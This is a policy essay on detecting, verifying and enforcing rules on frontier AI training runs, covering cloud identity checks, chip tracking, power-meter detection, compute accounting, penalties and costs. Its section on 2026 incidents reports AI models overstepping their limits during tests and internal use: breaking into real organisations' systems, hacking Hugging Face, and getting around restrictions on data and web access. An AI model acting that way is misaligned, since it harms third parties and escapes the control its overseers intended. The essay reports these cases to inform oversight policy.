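The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), would have made American cloud providers a source of early warning about foreign developers. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. When the customer was a company, providers would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it.

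A provider would then have had 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the model of chip
- how the customer protected its weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years

The reporting deadline ran from the deal, and customers normally book large clusters well ahead, so the report would often have arrived before training began. Providers couldn't have avoided the duty by not asking questions, because the rule's definition of "knowledge" included deliberately ignoring the facts. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to send similar reports to their American supplier, which would have passed them on. But the proposal left the technical test for a "large" model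 to later notices, so providers couldn't yet tell which deals they would have to report.

The rule applied only to foreign customers, so an American start-up could have rented the same cluster without any report. The rule also didn't apply to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, although it did cover training outside the United States on an American provider's own platform, as Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* points out.

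Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It reached the higher figure by assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud computing, so the true number was probably much closer to 25. Each firm would have paid about $9,440 to set up an identity-checking programme and about $39 to check each new customer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, burdensome and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. This objection is reasonable for ordinary hackers, who can rent a few servers under a false name and then abandon them, but it is much weaker for large training runs. A customer that spends $225 million on 100,000 chips has negotiated a contract with the provider, whose sales staff know who the customer is.

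Commerce never finalised the rule. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert lists the comments as still being processed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, also lists the rule as proposed. The 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, told Commerce to collect the reports on training. The identity checks came from a separate order of January 2021, so a later administration could revive them without reviving the training reports.

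Congress has since taken up a related problem, the renting of advanced chips over the internet. BIS controls exports of these chips but doesn't treat renting them out this way as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A foreign company that can't buy the chips may therefore be able to rent them. A 2025 advisory described by Kharon warned that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) therefore went slightly too far in saying that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access to the chips.

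The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to chips and punish violations. Officials would learn from licence applications who wanted to use the chips, but the bill is an export control, so it would do little to help them find an unreported run by an American developer.

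### Following the chips

A regulator could instead start with the hardware, since a frontier run requires a large number of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill aimed at smuggling to China, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The options for verifying location are inspections, statements from the company, or a signal from the chip itself.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but not to identify the building it is in.

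The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is fairly weak evidence. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them.

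A broader system looks less likely. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule could have given officials a fairly complete list of large foreign buyers. In the United States, the duty to report large clusters ended with the 2023 order that imposed it.

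Even a perfect register of chips would show who could carry out a large training run but not who had, because a company can use the same 100,000 chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Many companies own enough chips to do either.

### Reading the power meter

Power use may help to tell training from other work. During most large runs, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so the site's total power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method to pick out this rhythm even when its pace drifts. The method needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the site's operator.

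They tested the method on simulated data centres whose operators had declared that they were only running finished models. When operators did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They then tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only one worked. In its strongest form, this disguise hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but with a full day of readings the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

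In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. If that also held for large runs, disguising a $225 million run would raise its cost to between about $434 million and $826 million.

Day-long checks at 50 honest data centres, repeated every day, would produce about 18 false alarms a year, which a regulator could manage. But real data centres are messier than simulated ones, and the rhythm reveals that training is happening but not how many operations it uses. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect than pre-training, because a model's attempts at tasks look like ordinary use.

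### Checking how large the run was

Once officials know about a run, they can ask for the developer's records and compare them with the provider's bills. It is harder to check a company's claim that it has not carried out a large run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to do this, called compute accounting. The company lists everything its chips did over a period and shows that this work used their whole capacity, leaving none for a hidden run.

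The list doesn't have to be complete. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. On the earlier assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes 112 million chip-hours, so the company could rule one out by accounting for the other 104 million, or 48 per cent of the total. A cautious inspector would instead assume 8-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, in which case the run takes only 35 million chip-hours and the company would have to account for 84 per cent.

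The company could still make up entries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a declared task in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the task really took place. For example, an inspector could pick random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them from the saved weights and compare the results. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking 20 of them would expose at least one false entry with a probability of 88 per cent:

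1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only 1 per cent of entries were false, the probability of detection would drop to 18 per cent, but so few false entries could hardly hide a large run. Repeating 1 per cent of a $225 million run would cost about $2.25 million. The main obstacle is secrecy, because the inspector needs the weights and the training data, which are among the most valuable things the company owns.

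Chips with special hardware could avoid this by producing tamper-resistant receipts that prove how much computing a task used without revealing the data. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommended that Congress require chips with secure hardware for training advanced models and fund BIS to develop them. This looks promising for the 2030s, but it would do little about the millions of chips already in use unless their owners could add these functions later.

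### Runs spread over several sites

Developers increasingly have reason to train across several data centres, because one site may not have enough power. This makes runs harder to measure even if nobody is hiding anything. If a developer split a run of 1.2×10^26 operations equally among three cloud providers, each would handle 4×10^25 operations, well below the threshold. None of them would have to report anything if the rule applied to each contract separately.

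Researchers call the deliberate version of this "compute structuring", and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites work on detecting it. Banks face a similar problem with customers who split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Under a similar remedy, providers would report rentals well below the legal threshold, and a government office would add them up by the customer's ultimate owner. This would bring in many more reports from companies doing nothing unusual.

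Regulators could also restrict the connections between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into small groups and limiting how fast data can travel between them, so that the groups can't exchange updates quickly enough to train one model together. An inspector would then need to check only the connections. The limit would need revising whenever researchers found ways to train with less communication, and it could hinder legitimate work.

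### Checking that the developer met its duties

A regulator needs access to documents and people to check whether a company tested its model properly or told the truth about an incident, because bills and power meters can't show either. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors and independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have a right to both kinds of access. An IVO would also have to report any material limit on its access, so the Under Secretary would at least find out about a refusal. If a published report is too heavily redacted, officials could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

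Evaluators who work inside the company can notice things they wouldn't have known to request. For example, an evaluator who knows that the company has booked a cluster until March can ask why the declared run ended in January. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. But they would work at developers the government already knows about, and unreported runs may be more likely elsewhere.

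Employees are the best hope for finding unreported runs. An engineer who has worked on a run knows its size and purpose, and can tell officials which records to request. The Future of Life Institute proposed whistleblower protections for contractors and outsiders as well as employees, which would help because the people who install and maintain the chips often work for another company. The special protections in California and Illinois cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

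### What a breach would cost

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and breaks one rule for 60 days. The table shows the most it would pay.

| Rule | Penalty | 60-day breach | Share of training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 per day | $600,000 | 0.06% |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million | 0.1% to 0.3% |
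| FRONTIER Act, transparency and reporting duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $60 million | 6% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | $600 million | 60% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million per day | $1.2 billion | 120% |

The state figures count the whole breach as one violation. A court might find several, but SB 53 has no rule that each day is a separate violation. The company in this example could pay its maximum fine with half a day's training budget.

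A fine deters a company if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Skipping a report might save $1 million in staff time, so a $60 million federal fine outweighs the gain if the chance of detection is above about 1 in 60. That fine looks ample for enforcing a reporting duty but much too small for a duty that delays a run. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 60 days would cost $288 million, so a company could save money by breaking the rule even if it was certain to pay the fine.

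Court orders matter more in that situation. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the federal attorney general ask a court to enforce the transparency and registration duties, and a company that defied the court would risk punishment for contempt. This partly makes up for the small registration fine of $10,000 a day. A large developer could otherwise ignore the register for a year and pay $3.65 million. The bill's general penalty of $1 million a day also covers violations of "this section", which includes the registration rules, so a court might allow the higher amount. The drafters probably meant the $10,000 fine to apply, and they should make this clear.

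Fixed penalties also deter less as runs get more expensive. SB 1047 would have avoided this by setting its main penalties as a percentage of the cost of the model's training compute.

### Developers that train abroad

Governments can't easily inspect a data centre in another country or arrest its managers, but they can act against what a foreign developer has within their borders, usually customers, offices, bank accounts and suppliers.

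A company based in Singapore might train a model in Malaysia on American chips and sell access around the world. If it does enough business in California, the state can sue it for failing to publish a safety framework, and could collect a fine from its American accounts or payments. If the company has no assets in the United States, the state would struggle to collect, because courts rarely enforce foreign governments' fines.

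The federal government can also refuse to license further exports of advanced chips to a developer or its suppliers, which would hurt the developer even if it had no American customers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", wherever it trains. But the Act would have little practical effect on a developer that had already bought its chips and sold nothing to Americans.

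Britain doesn't control the supply of the leading chips, so it relies more on access to its market. While the Labour government was still planning a frontier AI bill, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggested in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that it cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. That would reach the Singaporean company even if it had no British customers, which the cyber bill's clause on critical suppliers would not do. Britain would then have a legal right to act, but a British court would still need something to seize or forbid.

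Caputo and colleagues therefore wanted Britain to rely on assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to act directly only in emergencies. This would save work and avoid disputes over who regulates whom. But most leading developers are American, and the United States has no federal regulator that could give a binding assurance about them. California or Illinois might be the closest substitute.

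Regulators usually rely on restricting market access to enforce rules against foreign developers, because it doesn't require another government's help and blocking sales is much easier than searching a foreign building. But this fails against a developer that keeps its model for internal use or publishes the weights for free, since neither has sales to lose.

### Who would do the work

Neither CAISI nor AISI was set up to find unreported training runs or enforce the rules, and their resources differ greatly. Britain announced £100 million for AISI's forerunner in 2023, and AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, about what Anthropic spent on computing every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

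ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The move may give them more influence over other departments, but it would be a bad arrangement for a regulator, because the White House has agreements with the companies the regulator would oversee and could press officials to overlook a breach or to pursue a company it disliked.

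In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The FRONTIER Act would give most of the new work to the Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Act's fees on developers would pay only for the register.

The checks described above would need much more money than this. Epoch AI's central forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. Repeating 1 per cent of each run would cost at least $67 million in total, almost seven times the 2024 allowance, excluding inspectors' pay. Developers could reasonably cover that cost, as it is about 1 per cent of what they spent on the runs, but no current law requires them to.

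## Weighing innovation against security

Checking large training runs properly would cost tens of millions of dollars, and lawmakers have to decide whether the added security is worth that cost and the other burdens on developers. The evidence on security and innovation is uneven. AI companies have described accidents with their own models in some detail, and researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. But nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of how rules on training runs affect innovation, so arguments about innovation rely on estimates, many of them from groups that want fewer rules.

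### What compliance costs

There seems to be no official figure for what SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 costs each developer. The closest is the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for its reporting rule, which comes to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by AEI, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, describes how California priced the hours spent complying with its privacy rules. The state averaged the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40 an hour. At that rate, 333 hours would cost less than $19,000. The real cost would be higher because a frontier developer's engineers and lawyers earn far more than $56.40 an hour.

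The table compares several possible costs with the $225 million cost of a run of 10^26 operations. The figures for staff, audits and tests are assumptions, set fairly high.

| Burden | Basis | Cost | Share of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports, low estimate | 333 hours at $56.40 | $19,000 a year | 0.01% |
| Quarterly reports, high estimate | 3,330 hours at $300 | $1 million a year | 0.4% |
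| Safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Ten staff at $500,000 each | $5 million a year | 2% |
| The same duties plus audits and extra tests | Assumed total | $20 million a year | 9% |
| Waiting 90 days for permission | 100,000 idle chips at $2 an hour | $432 million | 192% |

The $20 million would be 2 per cent or less of the developer's total spending on research computing, since final runs account for only a small share of that spending. Some of the work also gets cheaper with repetition. California expected later risk assessments under its privacy rules to cost 15 to 30 per cent of the first-year total, although a frontier developer may save less because its models change quickly.

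The paperwork for a reporting duty is a minor cost for a company that can afford a large training run, so cost is a weak objection to that kind of regulation. It is a strong objection to a slow licensing process, because the delay could be very expensive.

### Newcomers, universities and open-weight models

The compute and revenue tests in the state laws spare new companies all or most of the duties. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a finding that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Their worry is reasonable, but almost none of these businesses will train a frontier model, and the worry mostly concerns laws on using AI in areas such as hiring and lending.

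A licence would be harder on newcomers. Google can use its chips for other work during a review, while a start-up that has raised only enough money for one run may have no other use for its own. Start-ups also can't assume that their exemption will last. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

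Regulating large training runs poses little direct risk to universities. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), and few could afford a covered run anyway. Rules that reduce the supply of open-weight models would affect academics more, because some research requires access to the weights.

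AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes other benefits of open-weight models. Users can run them privately and adapt them, and the developer can't withdraw them later. They can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $85 with a closed Claude model of similar ability.

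Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, monitor or ban users, or repair a weak safeguard. A duty to publish a safety plan adds little to an open-weight developer's costs, but a licence that required monitoring after release would in effect ban open-weight models, since no developer could comply. Keeping these models available would require a separate standard, probably based on tests of the model with its safeguards removed.

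### The $600 billion claim

The largest figure in the American debate is an estimate that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade association CCIA, made the estimate in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The total consists of $39 billion in savings from cheaper contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

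For the contracts, Wagener assumed that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes its users 15 per cent more productive, and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 per cent:

$1.3 trillion × 0.15 × 0.20 = $39 billion

CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 per cent. The formula also works only if an extra 20 per cent of all workers start using AI. If 40 per cent already used it and their number grew by a fifth, only 8 per cent of workers would be new users, and the saving would be $15.6 billion. Contractors would also have to pass on the whole saving in lower prices.

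The tax figure has a much bigger problem. The calculation starts with a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that generative AI will raise American economic output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. Wagener phased in that gain evenly over ten years and multiplied it by 17.3 per cent, the average federal tax take. In 2035, for example, the gain is $659 billion and the extra tax is $114 billion.

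But the 1.5 per cent is everything that generative AI is expected to add to the economy. Wagener credited all of it to preempting state laws, which would be correct only if those laws would otherwise reduce AI's contribution to zero. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton estimates that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA therefore claims more for preemption alone than its source does for all of AI. Timing may explain part of the gap, because Penn Wharton expects the strongest boost in the early 2030s, while Wagener spreads the gains evenly, so the money arrives sooner.

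*How will AI impact the federal budget?*, by the centre-left think tank Third Way, estimates the total effect of AI at roughly $435 billion by 2035. It also says that the Congressional Budget Office already expects AI to raise growth modestly. Wagener used that office's forecast as the baseline without preemption, so Wagener's calculation may count some of the gain twice.

The answer depends mostly on how much of AI's benefit the state laws would really destroy:

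| Share of AI's benefit that preemption saves | From CCIA's $561 billion | From Penn Wharton's $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's assumption) | $561 billion | $400 billion |
| 25% | $140 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion | $4 billion |

Nobody has measured that share. In another version of the calculation, Wagener got a total of up to $269 billion, less than half as much. Even the revenue from AI as a whole is hard to predict. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports a Yale model in which slow AI growth barely changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth adds $216 billion.

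The claim also has little to do with training runs. CCIA's count of 131 new state AI laws uses data last updated on 10 July 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a law on frontier developers, so repealing all 131 would not change the rules on large runs.

### Trust and adoption

Supporters of regulation reply that safety rules could speed up adoption. A hospital can't easily test whether a model is safe, so it might buy one sooner if an independent examiner had checked it. ARI and its co-signatories argued in their September letter to the Senate that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endanger users.

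This is plausible, but the letter contains no measurement of how trust affects adoption. Penn Wharton found that in 2024, before any state law on frontier developers was in force, people were adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted earlier technologies. Lack of trust evidently wasn't stopping most users, though it may matter more to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. For now, the trust argument is no better supported than CCIA's 20 per cent figure.

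### The 2026 incidents

The security case has firmer evidence, because in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their limits during testing and internal use. The best-known incident is the Hugging Face hack, which prompted the kill switch bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

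Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar accident when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with its usual safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

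The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

The table applies three possible rules to these incidents. The second is a containment duty that covers tests as well as training.

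| Incident | Advance notice of training runs | Containment duty | Incident reports, as in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | Wouldn't have caught it | Would probably have caught it | Would probably have applied |
| OpenAI research model gains internet access, leading to the September pause | Wouldn't have caught it | Would have caught it | Would probably have applied |
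| Claude gets into real systems during a partner's tests | Wouldn't have caught it | Only if somebody had checked the partner's network | Would probably have applied, but months late in one case |
| Mythos 5 goes beyond AISI's test | Wouldn't have caught it | No, because AISI had chosen to allow internet access | Unclear, because AISI was running the test |
| Claude misuses real websites | Wouldn't have caught it | Partly, because Claude was allowed some web access | Unclear, because the bill doesn't define loss of control |

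Notifying officials of a training run would have caught none of these accidents. Officials would have known that a model existed and how large it was, but each accident depended on how somebody later connected and instructed it. Requiring a licence to start training would probably not have caught them either. Anthropic mistakenly believed the partner's tests had no internet access, and would presumably have repeated that mistake in its application.

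The incidents therefore support using training compute to identify developers, then regulating how they contain their models during training, testing and internal use. The incidents also count a little against compulsory government testing, since AISI's own test caused one of the accidents. More tests would risk more such accidents unless the testers also had to follow the containment rules.

### AI that speeds up AI research

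Another argument for oversight before release concerns what companies do with models internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the finding and its limits:

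- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.
- It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.
- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks.
- It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the effect on work without clear answers is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that AI could be less than a year from improving itself with little human help. That is possible, but the estimate is weak support for it because its range begins at almost no acceleration.

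The finding still matters for drafting rules. The acceleration comes from models that staff use inside the company, so a rule that applies only from release misses it. A compute threshold misses it too, because the extra progress comes from better research, not larger runs. Slow procedures also matter more, because at twice the earlier pace a company makes as much progress during a six-month review as it used to in a year.

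METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also checked Anthropic's own judgement of the danger. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Under SB 53, developers write such thresholds themselves and decide whether they have crossed them. METR's disagreement is a good argument for outside review of those decisions.

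### The race with China

The main security argument against strict rules is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones continued. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress, goes further and asserts, but does not show, that fragmented state regulation threatens national security. The three state laws on frontier developers don't make anyone wait to start a training run, and a few million dollars of paperwork won't determine whether American or Chinese companies lead.

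The argument is more serious against licences and pauses. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones with about a seventh as much computing power, so a large stock of chips evidently doesn't guarantee a long lead.

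Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the leading companies' real advantage is probably longer. Other measurements give different gaps:

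| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and saw the gap narrowing. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't clearly continue that trend, but the two organisations used different tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

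### How much time one country's rule buys

Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into well-defended networks, and the government forbids its release. If a Chinese developer, working independently, publishes an equally capable open-weight model six and a half months after the American one would have come out, the ban delays public access to that ability by at most that long. For general abilities, the same reasoning gives a delay of about three months. After that, anyone can download a model with fewer safeguards than the American company would have used.

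A temporary delay also reduces the lead over Chinese developers. The table assumes that they don't slow down at all and that they are 195 days behind in hacking ability.

| Delay to an American release | General lead left (from 93 days) | Hacking lead left (from 195 days) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay (reports and published plans) | 93 days | 195 days |
| 45 days (provisional order under the FRONTIER Act) | 48 days | 150 days |
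| 90 days (licence review) | 3 days | 105 days |
| 135 days (both FRONTIER Act orders) | None; the open-weight model arrives 42 days earlier | 60 days |

The general lead could be even shorter. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, only 64 days after the American release, so delaying that release by 90 days would have put it after Kimi's.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic about regulation, because Chinese developers may depend partly on American releases. If they distil a model's public outputs or copy its features, delaying the release delays them too. A licence review and a pause on training would both reduce the company's sales, but the company would lose less of its research lead during a review because it could keep using its model internally.

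The months matter most to people who defend computer systems. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied patches that hadn't yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need time to install patches as well as to write them.

The need for security is growing. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a fairly secure simulated network in every completed attempt. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so if open-weight models trail by six to seven months, a similar one would appear in March or April 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI had warned in July that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps in capability.

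Early access to a closed model would help defenders more than an equally long ban. If testers and makers of critical software get a model two months before release, they gain two months to prepare without giving up any of the lead. A ban that also kept the model from them would waste the delay. This is one reason the British government worries so much about losing early access.

American rules have even less effect on open-weight models. A licence could have kept Ergo off the internet, but anyone could already download Kimi, a stronger model. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations might not count Ergo as a frontier model. Raschka lists it with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of which are used for each token. Reaching the threshold in pre-training would take about 300 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as in the earlier example, although heavy reinforcement learning could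 make up some of the difference.

### Files worth stealing

Oversight can also help a rival directly if the government fails to protect the information it collects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A law that required every leading company to file such evidence would put their best research methods in one government office.

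SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. The exemption stops competitors from requesting the reports, but a foreign intelligence service could still hack in and steal them. AI models that can break into well-defended networks increase that risk each year.

As with the 2024 reporting rule, brief notices and inspections on the company's premises would avoid most of the risk of theft. The companies are also targets, so a rule that improves their security could prevent more theft than it causes.

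### Comparing the four approaches

The scores below are judgements for an American developer that trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Published plans include incident reports and yearly audits, as in Illinois. The Cost column shows the burden on innovation, so a low score is good there and bad in the other columns. The approaches depend on one another, because officials can't pause a run unless someone has reported it.

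| Approach | Cost | Security gain | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to government | Low: about $1 million a year even on a high estimate, with no waiting | Low: officials can prepare tests and offer security advice, but would have prevented none of the 2026 incidents | Medium: a large run leaves traces with cloud providers and power companies, but nobody checks them routinely |
| Published plans | Low: perhaps $5 million to $20 million a year, with no waiting | Medium: outsiders can catch broken promises and learn from accidents, but each company sets its own standard | Medium: auditors can compare conduct with a written plan, but vague wording and small state fines weaken it |
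| Licences | High: a 90-day wait could cost more than the run and use up almost all of the general lead | Medium: tests can stop a dangerous release, but a licence to train relies on guesses and foreign models still arrive | Medium: officials can block sales fairly easily, but internal use is hard to see and reviews need scarce experts |
| Pause powers | Low until used, then high: about $4.8 million a day for 100,000 idle chips | High for a danger that officials notice in time, otherwise none | High against a known American developer, but none against copies already downloaded or runs beyond American reach |
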